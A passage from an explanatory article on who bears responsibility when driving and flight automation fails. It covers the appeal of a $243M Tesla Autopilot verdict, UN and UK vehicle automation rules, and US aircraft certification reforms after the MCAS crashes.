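In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia supported Tesla, asking the court to reverse the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation Tesla owes. That limit would reduce the total from about $243 million to about $170 million.

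The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), written with three other business groups, warns that the verdict will discourage new safety features. A manufacturer that adds one could be liable for not adding more. This is a real risk, particularly for features that prevent many crashes and contribute to a few. But removing liability would weaken the incentive to pay for better driver monitoring, and the brief does not measure either effect.

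The plaintiffs replied in September that the jury had heard enough evidence that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety, according to Curley's *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026). On 9 November, Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026) reported that Tesla was again blaming the driver's recklessness, not any defect. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. A Florida bill to limit the liability of makers of such systems died in committee in March, but its sponsor can reintroduce it.

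### Which rules are in force?

A lawsuit assigns responsibility after someone has been hurt. Legislators and regulators can instead assign it in advance, and they have done so in different ways:

| Rule | Who is responsible | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171, driver assistance | The driver, but the manufacturer must guard against misuse | In force since September 2024 |
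| UN Regulation 157, automated lane keeping | The regulation sets technical duties for the system; national law decides who is liable | In force since January 2021 |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | A company answers for how the car drives itself | Passed in May 2024; the full system is planned for late 2027 |
| UN rules on fully automated driving | The manufacturer must demonstrate safety; national law decides who is liable | Adopted in June 2026, not yet in force |
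| US Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act | The manufacturer must disclose critical systems to the regulator | In force since December 2020 |

The UK Act comes closest to removing the double bind. It requires a company to take responsibility for how each self-driving car authorised by the government drives. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is the "user-in-charge" and cannot be prosecuted for how it drives, for instance if it speeds or runs a red light. They still have duties such as having insurance and being fit to drive.

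If the car issues a takeover request, which the Act calls a transition demand, the user-in-charge must take control within the period allowed. Once that period ends, they can be liable again. The car must give them enough time and deal safely with a failure to respond. The Act therefore makes a person responsible for answering a request, but not for noticing that the automation has failed without warning.

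McGee would not have had this protection, because the Act covers only cars that can drive safely without a person monitoring them. Someone supervising a Level 2 system is still the driver. However, the Act creates offences for marketing that could make people think a Level 2 car drives itself. The government has planned to start the full system in the second half of 2027, so the protection does not appear to cover any ordinary motorist yet.

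UN Regulation 171 covers the systems that leave the driver in charge, and it keeps the driver responsible at all times. But the car must monitor whether the driver is engaged, give increasingly strong warnings and eventually stop if the driver does not respond. The manufacturer must also guard against foreseeable misuse and must not describe the system misleadingly. In effect, these rules assume, as Canellas and Haga argue, that designers can foresee inattention. But the car can warn only about limits it detects, so the driver still has to deal with silent failures.

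The regulation applies only in countries that have adopted it. The United States does not take part in the UN agreement behind it and does not appear to have an equivalent federal standard for Level 2 systems.

The UN rules adopted in June 2026 cover cars that do not need a supervising driver. Countries have six months to object before a new UN Regulation can take effect, so these rules could not yet be in force in early December. They require manufacturers to show that the car is safe, including when something fails. Liability for a crash remains a matter for national law.

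### Aircraft certification after MCAS

After the two MCAS crashes, the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Airliner manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change the aircraft's flight path or speed without a command from the crew, including how it works and how it can fail. This addresses hidden tasks directly, because a regulator can't question an assumption about a system it doesn't understand.

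The Act also required the FAA to improve how safety assessments account for human behaviour, the weakness in Boeing's four-second assumption. In August 2024, the FAA issued a new rule on safety assessments for large aircraft, which took effect that September. It tightened the requirements for latent failures, meaning faults that stay undetected until something else goes wrong. It did not set a standard response time for pilots, so the FAA still has to judge whether each manufacturer's assumptions are realistic. The rule applies mainly to new designs and significant changes, and most airliners flying today were certified under older rules.
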